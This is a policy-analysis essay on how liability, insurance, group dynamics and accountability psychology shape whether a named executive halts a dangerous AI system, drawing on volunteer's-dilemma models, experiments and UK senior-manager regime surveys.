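Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a group in which any one member can benefit everyone by bearing a cost alone. Suppose that n people can each stop a system at a personal cost c, and that each gains b, which is larger than c, if anyone stops it. They decide at the same time, without talking. Each would stop the system if nobody else was going to, but would rather someone else did.

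If all n people behave alike, the game has one equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability. That probability must leave each person indifferent between acting and waiting, since anyone with a clear preference would simply follow it. Someone who acts is sure of b − c. Someone who waits gets b unless the other n − 1 people all wait too. These are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is exactly c/b. Each person therefore waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

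(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the personal loss from acting is 30% of the benefit, each of two people acts with probability 70%, and the chance that neither does is 9%. With five people, each acts with probability 26%, and the chance that nobody does is about 22%. That chance rises towards 30% as the group grows. When only one person can act, the chance of inaction is zero, because there is nobody to wait for and the benefit exceeds the loss. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that larger groups fail more often even if only one of several volunteers has to do the job.

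With n players, the volunteer's dilemma also has n lopsided equilibria, in each of which one player acts and the others don't. A law that names an executive in effect selects one of these, and in theory it can do this without a penalty. If everyone expects the executive to act, the others will wait, and the executive, knowing this, does better by acting. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely. A company can have that conversation in advance by drawing up a responsibilities map.

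Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested the game on 648 people. Each decided once whether to pay a set cost, either €5 or €8, so that everyone in their group would receive €10. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. These groups earned only 61% and 34% of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer each, which suggests how much small groups could gain by settling on one person.

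Larger groups did much better than the theory predicts. All sixteen groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, whereas the formula puts the chance of inaction at nearly a half at the lower cost and nearly four fifths at the higher. That is a small sample, but *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that inaction became rarer as groups grew. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that individuals act less often in larger groups, but that the groups typically don't fail more often.

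*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which one participant steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders helped immediately. In pairs, most waited several seconds, and in groups of four they waited longer. Yet victims with more bystanders got help sooner and more often, because about 30% of participants never helped anyone, and a large group rarely consists entirely of such people.

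This seriously weakens the case for a single decider. If 30% of executives were equally unwilling to act, a company relying on one executive would have a 30% chance of picking someone who would never stop a system. With four independent deciders, the chance that all of them were unwilling would be under 1%. The formula favours a lone decider because it assumes that everybody finds acting worthwhile. If people differ on this, a company has a further reason to let others start a temporary pause, even when it names one executive.

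The players in Diekmann's game also know that someone needs to act. Friehe and Tabbach (2018), in *Volunteer's Uncertainty Dilemma*, show that uncertainty about the danger can lead to tragic inaction even when nobody has a reason to leave the job to others. Naming one person to act would not remove this cause of inaction.

### When one person decides

Suppose now that an executive alone decides whether to halt a system, and thinks that it is dangerous with probability p. A false halt costs the executive c, perhaps through a lost bonus or a lost job. A missed halt brings a personal penalty L, but only with probability q, because investigators may never discover the failure or prove fault. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of halting is then (1 − p)c and the expected cost of carrying on is pqL, so an executive who wants to keep expected losses down halts only if

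p > c/(c + qL).

In an invented example, a false halt costs the executive £2 million, and a missed halt carries a 10% chance of a £1 million penalty, for an expected penalty of £100,000. The executive then stops the system only if the probability that it is dangerous is above about 95%. If the company promises to protect most of the executive's pay after a halt, reducing the cost of a false halt to £100,000, the threshold drops to 50%.

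Society has more at stake than the executive. If a false halt costs society £50 million and a missed halt does £5 billion of harm, society should stop the system when the probability that a halt is needed reaches about 1%. Even the executive with protected pay would accept a risk fifty times as high before stopping it.

When evidence builds up gradually, an executive with a higher threshold stops the system later. Suppose that the office agent's eleven flagged sessions on the first Monday pointed to a 5% chance of danger, and the sixty a week later to a 60% chance. It would have been best for society to stop the agent on the first day. The executive with protected pay would have stopped it late in the week, and the executive with £2 million at risk would still have been running it on the second Monday.

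Only the ratio between the expected penalty and c, the executive's cost of a false halt, matters, so a lawmaker can change either. The expected penalty has to be 100 times c to bring the executive's threshold down to society's. If c is £2 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty would have to be £2 billion. If c is £100,000, it would have to be £100 million. It would be much cheaper to leave the penalty at £1 million and make sure that a false halt costs the executive no more than £1,000.

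The model's assumption that a correct halt costs the executive nothing is optimistic. Once a system is off, the danger may never become apparent, and colleagues may blame the executive for the lost revenue whether or not the halt was correct. If every halt costs the executive c, the threshold becomes c/(qL). The executive with protected pay would then have to be certain of the danger before halting, and the one with £2 million at risk would not halt even if certain. Society's threshold stays at 1%. A rule that protected only halts that later proved right would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

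### Why punish the executive as well as the company

A company that bore the full cost of both a halt and a disaster would have the same 1% threshold as society. Its board would then want to reward executives for halting in time, and the law could leave discipline to the board. Kraakman (1998) reviews the economic case for this approach in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*. Companies can often watch their staff more closely than courts can, and they can reorganise work to make it safer. An injured outsider may also find it extremely expensive to discover which of many employees was at fault.

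The main economic argument for adding personal liability is that a company may be unable to punish its own people severely enough. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, illustrate this with an employee who could cause an accident doing $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if careful, and care takes $2,000 worth of effort. Care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000.

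In one example, a company must pay for any accident, but its harshest penalty for the employee is withholding a year's wages, about $32,000. Being careful lowers the employee's chance of losing those wages by three percentage points. That is worth about $970 to the employee, which is too little to justify the effort, so the employee is careless. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, being careful saves the employee about $4,000 on average, which is enough to justify the effort.

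The employee will want higher pay for running this risk. In the example, the extra pay is $1,000 a year, the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. The company is still better off, because its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the law deducts the employee's fine from what the company owes, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. The employee still has an incentive to take care despite the extra pay, because taking care makes the fine less likely.

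How the company pays the extra money strongly affects halt decisions. A fixed supplement to salary doesn't change the executive's threshold, but a bonus that depends on keeping the product running raises c. In the invented example, where the expected penalty for a missed halt is £100,000, a £100,000 bonus for leaving the system on would fully offset the penalty, even for an executive certain of the danger.

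Polinsky and Shavell's result depends on employees' limited personal wealth. If employees could pay for all the harm they might do, their companies could make them careful without help from the state. In another of their examples, where the harm is $1 million, the company would need to be able to collect $939,000 from the employee. No ordinary executive could pay for a £5 billion disaster, and the state cannot collect more than a person has either. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider prison, which Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) also regard as a possible second-best when personal assets or legal caps keep fines too low.

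Great wealth creates a different problem. Suppose a founder owns £2 billion of a developer's shares and a false halt would lower their value by 1%, or £20 million. A 10% chance of a £1 million fine would then leave the founder's threshold for halting at 99.5%.

Polinsky and Shavell would hold the company liable for all harm but punish employees only for negligence. An employee who meets the required standard then escapes the fine, which is a stronger reason to meet it than a lower risk of being fined. On their figures, the fine would have to be about $34,000 to make care worthwhile if the state fined the employee after every accident, but only about $26,000 if it exempted careful employees. Punishing only negligence also makes prison more acceptable, because the threat can work without anyone going to jail. But all this requires courts to observe how careful someone was. They could check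 whether an executive halted a system within a day of a specified warning far more easily than whether the executive weighed the evidence well.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the employee takes less care than the company wants. An AI developer, however, may itself want the system to stay on. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, model a company that profits from wrongdoing and pays an employee to carry it out. They find that punishing the employee adds deterrence when the company is too poor to pay a sufficient fine. In the invented example, a developer with only £500 million to lose would halt at a probability of about 9%, and a larger fine would not lower that figure because the company could not pay it. A penalty on the executive could still make a difference, as long as the company could not buy the executive's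 cooperation.

The company might also choose a more accommodating executive. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) applies the term to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants and lawyers whose work a fraudulent client needs. An executive whose consent a company needs to keep a system running has much the same power. Kraakman notes in a later review that the success of relying on gatekeepers depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can get around an honest one. A company can easily do so if it is able to dismiss its named executive for halting a system, or to appoint someone who never will.

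### How files, insurance and other deciders weaken the penalty

Records that help show the executive took reasonable steps lower q, the chance of being punished for failing to halt a system that should have been halted. So besides halting the system or ignoring the warning, the executive can commission an outside review while the system keeps running.

Suppose that a review costs the executive £5,000 worth of trouble, reduces the chance of punishment from 10% to 2%, and reveals nothing new. With c at £100,000 and L at £1 million, the executive ignores the warning if the probability of danger is below about 6%, orders the review if it is between 6% and 79%, and halts the system if it is higher. Without the option of a review, the executive would halt at 50%, so between 50% and 79% the review replaces a halt. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the same weakness among the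 recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability: gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

The result depends on the review being uninformative and on the law giving credit for it. A quick test that separates dangerous systems from safe ones may be worth a short delay. A legislature can also stop giving credit for paperwork by requiring the halt itself once a specified warning appears.

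Looking for evidence can also raise q, because an investigator may later use what the company found. Kraakman's review describes this problem for companies that are liable regardless of fault. Closer monitoring prevents some misconduct but makes the rest easier to prove, so a company may prefer not to look. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring for the misconduct the penalties are meant to prevent. A duty to find out, like the one on UK senior managers, works against the incentive not to look.

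Insurance lowers L, and so do indemnities, which are promises by the company to cover an executive's losses. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had liability insurance for directors and officers. If insurance pays 80% of the £1 million penalty, the executive with protected pay halts at 83% instead of 50%. If it pays the whole penalty, that executive halts only when certain. Insurance cannot remove a prison sentence or restore a lost career, so those penalties still deter.

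The UK rule against insuring regulatory fines looks sensible in this model, but Mullin and Snyder conclude that banning indemnities is usually inefficient. Courts sometimes punish innocent people, and a company can bear that risk better than a risk-averse employee can. In their model, a ban also burdens honest companies more than dishonest ones. They make one exception, because an executive who has to pay the fine personally has a reason to testify against the company in return for a lower fine. Polinsky and Shavell would also allow insurance, provided that the employee and the company together pay for the full harm. Both arguments assume that the authorities can make the total penalty large enough. If a disaster would cost more than the company and its executives own, that assumption fails and the case for a ban is stronger.

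The penalty can also weaken when other people have the power to stop the system. If the executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the cloud host or the regulator will step in first, and expects no punishment if they do, the expected penalty halves and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. The volunteer's dilemma then returns, even though there is a named executive. A law can prevent this by punishing the executive for delaying even when someone else ends the danger.

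| Invented case | Cost of a false halt | Chance of penalty | Penalty after any insurance | Halts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected executive | £2m | 10% | £1m | 95% |
| Executive with protected pay | £100,000 | 10% | £1m | 50% |
| Protected pay and a free paper trail | £100,000 | 2% | £1m | 83% |
| Protected pay and 80% insurance | £100,000 | 10% | £200,000 | 83% |
| Protected pay, paper trail and insurance | £100,000 | 2% | £200,000 | 96% |
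| Severe penalty and almost costless halts | £10,000 | 50% | £20m | 0.1% |
| Society as a whole | £50m | Certain harm | £5bn of harm | 1% |

### When the penalty is too large

An executive who faces a 50% chance of losing £20 million for failing to stop a dangerous AI system, but loses only £10,000 for stopping a safe one, will stop a system once the probability of danger reaches 0.1%. At a probability of 0.2%, stopping the system would avoid £10 million of expected harm but cost nearly £50 million. The executive would still stop it because customers and shareholders would bear almost all of that cost.

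Legal mistakes make such caution more likely. Polinsky and Shavell note that employees who fear being wrongly found negligent may take more care than the law demands or avoid valuable work altogether, especially if they strongly dislike risk. Kraakman's review mentions a related argument for holding the company liable instead of its managers, who may comply excessively at the company's expense to protect themselves. Hamdani and Kraakman (2006) write in *Rewarding Directors* that American law largely shields company directors because lawmakers fear that directors would otherwise refuse to serve or become too cautious. The law does not protect directors completely because boards would then have dangerously little reason to monitor chief executives.

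Whether an AI executive halts a system too often depends on the size of the harm, which is also the most disputed figure. If a missed halt would cost £500 billion instead of £5 billion, the probability of harm at which society would want a halt falls to 0.01%, and the executive's threshold of 0.1% is ten times too high.

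## Experiments on accountability and inaction

In the incentive models, an executive weighs the odds correctly and acts on them. Psychologists have tested how people behave when someone else might act first, or when they know they will have to explain themselves afterwards. Their experiments support giving one person the decision, but also suggest that the wrong kind of accountability leads people to delay.

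### Alone and in groups

The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less readily in an emergency when they believe others are present. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, demonstrated it with 72 students at New York University who thought they were joining a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a small room, heard the others over an intercom and could not confer with them. The other voices were recordings. One belonged to a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long the student took to come out and tell someone.

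The main comparison involved 52 women, grouped by how many other people they thought were listening. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of n listeners helps, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the share of individuals who helped.

| Other listeners | Students who reported by the end of the seizure | Average time to report | Victim's chance of help by then |
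|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

A student who thought four others were listening was much less likely to act than one who thought nobody else was. But a victim with five such listeners would have had almost the same chance of getting help by the end of the seizure as a victim with one listener. The larger group mainly delayed help. After 45 seconds, the chance of help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. A similar delay in stopping an AI system matters if the system does more damage every day, even if somebody eventually stops it.

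The students who stayed in their rooms seemed to Darley and Latané to be still undecided about helping, rather than decided against it. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in, they often asked whether the victim was all right. However, almost everyone who came out did so within three minutes.

Somebody usually does step in when a conflict breaks out in public. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, analysed 219 arguments and fights filmed by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9% of them. On average, about four of the 16 bystanders present intervened, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. This is compatible with the laboratory result, since most individuals still did nothing. The researchers also counted a calming gesture as an intervention,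 which is a much smaller step than shutting down a product.

People in a street can see the danger and whether anyone is dealing with it. The four people in the invented case are more like the students with headphones, because each knows that others have heard the alarm but doesn't know what they are doing about it. A shared log showing who has responded to an alarm would remove some of that uncertainty, whether or not the law named an executive.

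### When having to explain oneself helps

Giving one person the decision removes the temptation to wait for somebody else. Making that person accountable means they also expect to have to justify the decision later. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on this expectation in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only under narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know which answer their audience prefers. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the decision was reached.

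In other conditions, people tend to look for a position they can defend. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked students for their thoughts on political controversies. Students who knew their audience's views moved towards those views. Those who did not know the audience's views considered more sides of the question, but students who had already stated a position mostly defended it.

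An executive at an AI developer who must decide whether to stop a system will often have approved its release. Having already taken a position, the executive may respond to a regulator's questions by defending the release better instead of looking at the evidence afresh. A company could avoid this by giving the halt decision to someone who did not approve the release, as long as that person has the authority to carry it out.

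Executives also answer to several audiences, and they usually know what the audience inside the company wants. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A named executive whose colleagues want to keep the product running may respond more to them than to a regulator who will ask questions only after a disaster.

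Thinking harder does not always improve a judgment. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked participants to make predictions from useful evidence, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened people's predictions, and accountability strengthened this effect. An executive reading a thorough briefing on the office agent might similarly let the agent's excellent customer ratings make the eleven flagged sessions seem less serious.

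### When a change creates victims

In one of the experiments closest to a halt decision, Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their judgment. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. When such a drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

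Accountability therefore increased both forms of deferral in this experiment. Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to people feeling losses more strongly than equal gains and wanting to avoid blame. These motives reinforce each other, and both discourage a change that would hurt identifiable people.

These motives would have opposite effects before and after an AI system's release. Before release, the change is putting the system into use, so an accountable executive would hesitate to approve it. After release, the change is shutting it down. Several thousand businesses would lose a working product and know whom to blame, while the people protected by the shutdown might never learn they had been in danger, so the executive would be inclined to leave the system on. The experiment supports the first prediction more directly, because the extra delay and buck-passing involved drugs that were not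 yet on sale.

Other studies have found resistance to beneficial changes even when nobody has to answer for the choice. In Baron and Jurney's *Norms against voting for coerced reform* (1993), participants sometimes refused to support laws or binding agreements that they thought would improve matters. One reason they gave was that the reform would harm some group, even though it would help many others.

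A related pattern, omission bias, is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Many participants would refuse the vaccine unless it killed far fewer than 10. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that the way participants were questioned had exaggerated the effect, so its size is uncertain. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) also studied decisions whose outcomes participants already knew, so uncertainty about the consequences could not explain any bias in those cases.

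In most of these examples, doing nothing also keeps things as they are. Ritov and Baron separated the two in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted. Participants still tended to prefer doing nothing. This matters for how a law should set defaults, because a preference for inaction leads to missed halts if an AI system runs until someone stops it, but to halts if the system shuts down unless a named person renews its permission. The monthly signature suggested earlier would have this advantage only if the system actually shut down when nobody signed.

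*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager chooses an option that is safer for themselves over the one that is best for the organisation. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and on average about a quarter of the ten were. The survey cannot show that accountability caused these decisions. If a shutdown were easier to defend than a disaster, defensive executives would stop an AI system too often rather than leave it running.

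### Sticking with a failing project

Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people put more into a project because they have already backed it, despite signs that it is failing. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to prevent this. Business students played managers and chose which of two products should receive extra marketing money. They then learned that their choice had done badly, and had to divide a further budget between the two.

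The researchers compared process accountability (being judged on how one decided) with outcome accountability (being judged on the result). Students under process accountability put less of the new money into the failing product. They could defend changing their minds as a sensible response to new information, while students judged on outcomes could still hope that the product would recover and prove their first choice right.

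Two other techniques in the experiment reduced commitment. One was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the product missed it. An AI developer could similarly decide before release which warning signs would require a halt. The other was to make failure less threatening to the person who had made the original choice. Protecting an executive's pay after a halt would partly do this, but the executive would still face the embarrassment of having approved a dangerous system.

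Threatening decision-makers may make them slower to reverse a bad decision. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger cite an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which people playing managers with insecure jobs were more likely to keep backing a failing policy. An executive who expects a mistaken AI release to end their career may therefore take longer to admit the mistake. The incentive models omit this effect because they treat the penalty only as a consequence of waiting. In practice, a penalty could lose some of its deterrent effect if it also makes an earlier mistake painful to admit.

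Process accountability has weaknesses too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations judge their managers, reviews the experiments that favour process accountability but also points out what that research overlooks. The students in Simonson and Staw's experiment could take time to think without anything getting worse, but an executive whose AI system is causing damage needs a deadline as well as a good procedure.

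### Accountable people and automated systems

An AI developer's executive will depend heavily on monitoring software and so risks automation bias, which means relying too much on what an automated system reports. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. An executive could therefore fail to stop an AI system when necessary, or stop one unnecessarily if the software raised a false alarm.

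In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to have to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed of response, did not have the same benefit. Holding an executive accountable mainly for keeping an AI service available might similarly fail to make them more attentive to its dangers.

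Professional pilots responded differently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights, and attempts to make them feel more accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of these attempts, made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Experienced executives are probably more like the pilots than the students. If so, a law may not make executives who already take the job seriously feel much more responsible.

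More recent work shows that people also fail to correct AI systems for reasons unrelated to liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Stopping an AI service takes much more effort than correcting a label, so a developer should make the shutdown procedure quick and rehearse it.

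Professional knowledge offers only partial protection against AI's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work wrongly graded 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had graded it. The page also showed which answers were correct. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the right mark if they thought an AI had given the 5. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference, so the teachers did not defer to AI in every case. The experiment didn't vary whether the teachers were accountable, so it cannot show whether accountability would have helped.

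People feel less responsible when an AI system leaves them no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI aid offered them six, four, two or one possible actions, and they could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash. Participants offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

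A company could create the same situation for its named executive by sending only a recommendation to keep the AI system running, with a space for a signature. The executive would be legally responsible but might not feel responsible. Also presenting a workable plan for a halt would give the executive a real choice. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), a study of a legal decision, suggests that observers, too, may distinguish a reviewer who independently evaluates AI advice from one who merely confirms it. But several features of the study's scenarios changed together, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

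An executive will also consider how others would judge a halt afterwards. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had either accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted a standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, too close to count as a difference. German doctors and laypeople also gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected a standard dose.

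If people judge executives in the same way, an executive will look worst for halting an AI system when the monitoring software reports no problem and competitors keep similar systems running. If the software recommends a halt that would be unusual in the industry, ignoring the recommendation may look about as reasonable as following it. Both results would encourage an executive to leave the system on. Requiring a halt after specified warnings would counter this, because ignoring such a warning would then be a departure from normal practice.

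Relying on a human adviser instead of software might not help the executive much. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers placed slightly more responsibility on human advisers than on AI ones, but they did not punish people less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

### Which kind of accountability would help

No one in these experiments risked prison, an industry ban or the loss of a career for their decision, and most had no boss who would remember what they had done. Real penalties would probably make executives both more careful and more self-protective, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be larger. Real companies also put pressure on decision-makers both before and after a decision. Brown's advertising staff came closest to working under such pressure, and accountability did not reliably make them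 more accurate.

Given those limits, the results suggest that accountability helps when people know in advance that others will judge how they decide, but that it can make people put off decisions more when whoever acts gets the blame. Simonson and Staw's experiment supports the first point, and Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment fits the second.

Some of the other studies fit this pattern less well. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study improved when they were accountable for accuracy, which is closer to an outcome than a process. Accountability may have helped because they could improve their accuracy by checking the instruments, whereas thinking harder about a failed product cannot make it succeed. The pilots did not improve. The participants who gave too much weight to irrelevant details did so because they were trying to be thorough, and demanding a careful process could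 make that error worse.

A standard known in advance is also in some tension with Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people think best when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. The two are compatible if the executive knows which steps to take but not which answer the regulator would prefer. For example, a law could require the executive to read the flagged logs, hear from the safety head in person and record a decision to halt the system or keep it running, all within 24 hours of a specified warning. The law would penalize the executive for missing a step or the deadline, but not for a halt that proved unnecessary.

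## What surveys, interviews and enforcement records show about the UK regime

Senior managers in British finance, unlike the students in those experiments, can lose their careers over a bad decision. Nearly all who have answered surveys think the SM&CR has improved behaviour, and regulators have punished very few senior managers. The low number of penalties could mean that the regime prevents trouble, or that executives have little to fear from it. The surveys can't show which is true, because most respondents had a stake in the answer.

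### What firms told the regulator

In early 2020, the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 of the banks and insurers it supervises, and 120 replied. Each firm received two sets of questions, one for the senior manager responsible for introducing the regime and one for the team that ran it day to day. Among the senior managers, 94% thought the SM&CR had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour across the industry, as did 96% of the teams, which answered on behalf of their firms.

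The response rate was excellent, but the choice of respondents was a problem because every senior manager who answered ran the regime at their own firm and was partly assessing their own work. They were also reporting to the PRA, which could punish them. The PRA acknowledged the difficulty of surveying firms it regulates and recommended "a degree of caution, rather than declare the 'job done'".

Respondents were less enthusiastic about changes they could observe directly. Of the senior managers, 83% saw an improvement in their own and their immediate colleagues' working practices, while 14% saw no change. Among firms, 94% thought handovers between managers had improved and 71% thought their culture had. Only 47% had seen any improvement in their whistleblowing procedures, which an engineer worried about an AI system would depend on heavily.

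Firms have also given different answers when asked for a different purpose. In the 2020 survey, 86% said that the Certification Regime, which covers staff below the senior managers, always or mostly improved behaviour. Five years later, the government asked whether to remove the regime from statute, and a large majority of respondents said yes. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026), these respondents saw no clear evidence that the legislation improved accountability. The two groups of respondents were different, and a firm can value a practice while disliking the law that imposes it. Even so, a survey run by a supervisor probably overstates how much firms value the supervisor's rules.

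Opinion was also favourable among the 140 organisations and individuals that responded to a discussion paper in 2023. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) reports that 89% agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 71% that it had improved conduct and financial soundness. Only 57% agreed that it had made it easier for firms to discipline their own staff. These percentages are partly estimates, because the FCA had to judge the sentiment of responses that didn't use its survey form.

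In 2019 the PRA also surveyed its own supervisors, and about 70% said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors see many firms closely and have less reason than a bank to flatter the PRA. But they work for one of the regime's designers, and about 30% of them did not say that it had helped, even after three years.

None of these surveys covered whether managers had become quicker to stop something dangerous. The PRA's closest question was about risk aversion, which half the firms thought the regime had increased in the industry. Some of those firms blamed uncertainty about what records the regulators expected managers to keep. The PRA also found that 93% of firms believed people at the right level of seniority were making decisions, while most of the others said decisions tended to be sent too far up. At an AI developer, that tendency could delay stopping a system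 even if everyone involved was careful.

### What staff noticed

The Banking Standards Board, a body that banks and building societies funded to raise standards, asked their employees each year whether their senior leaders took responsibility, particularly when something went wrong. The share who said they did rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The PRA cites this result as independent support for its own findings. It is the most persuasive of the survey results because the employees were judging their bosses and were not talking to a regulator.

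The increase is still hard to attribute to the SM&CR. The survey covered a growing range of employees, so part of the change could come from who was answering. There was no comparison group of similar staff outside the regime, and the 2016 figure comes from the regime's first year, so it can't show whether opinion was already improving. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, most banks had begun trying to change their culture before the regime began, in response to past scandals and other new rules. After three years, a third of employees still did not agree that their leaders took responsibility.

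### Greater care and "cover your back"

For that 2019 stocktake, the FCA drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, along with trade associations and the regulators' own staff. It did not check what they said against documents. Senior managers could explain clearly what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business. They were reluctant to say what good conduct would look like and wanted the FCA to tell them. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation and that managers should do what they reasonably could to prevent misconduct.

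Both positions are understandable, but this uncertainty would be harmful when a manager has to decide whether to stop an AI system. The experiments suggest that accountability works best when people know in advance how others will judge their decisions. A manager who doesn't know which steps will count has a reason to take every step that leaves a record, and many of those steps take time.

The FCA also found that firms had tightened their approval of new products and businesses, and that this might have made them more wary of innovation. This fits Tetlock and Boettger's experiment on drug approvals, in which accountable people were especially unwilling to let a risky drug onto the market. The stocktake describes no similar tightening for products that firms were already selling. A similar regime for AI could therefore make executives slower to release a system without making them quicker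 to withdraw one.

Several years later, senior industry insiders gave mixed accounts in Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some had seen more conscientious decisions, greater professionalism and clearer records of how managers reached their conclusions. Others described managers who "lawyer up", avoid risk and adopt a "cover your back" mentality.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same record can both help a manager think harder about a decision and serve as a defence later. A manager who writes down the reasons for keeping a product on sale may be doing it for either purpose, and the note will look much the same. It would be more useful to know how often writing the note changed the decision, and whether the manager wrote it before or after deciding. In the incentive model, a file that protects the executive but contains no new information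 can substitute for stopping the system.

Most respondents to the FCA thought that individual accountability fitted well with a board's collective responsibility. Some reported that non-executive directors challenged management more firmly now that their own duties were clearer. A minority feared that senior managers would retreat into silos and protect themselves. If they are right, making a named executive responsible for stopping an AI system could backfire. The executive would depend on engineers, product managers and the cloud host for warnings, and all of them might become more careful about what they put in writing.

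There is only modest evidence that personal liability drives away good candidates. Of the firms the PRA surveyed, 83% said the regime had not made any role hard to fill, and Hickman and Brener found no sign that candidates were demanding "danger money". A few firms struggled to recruit chief operations officers and chief risk officers, partly because the jobs carry such broad responsibilities. Those are probably the two banking roles most like that of an executive who must decide whether to stop an AI system.

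### Discipline and pay inside firms

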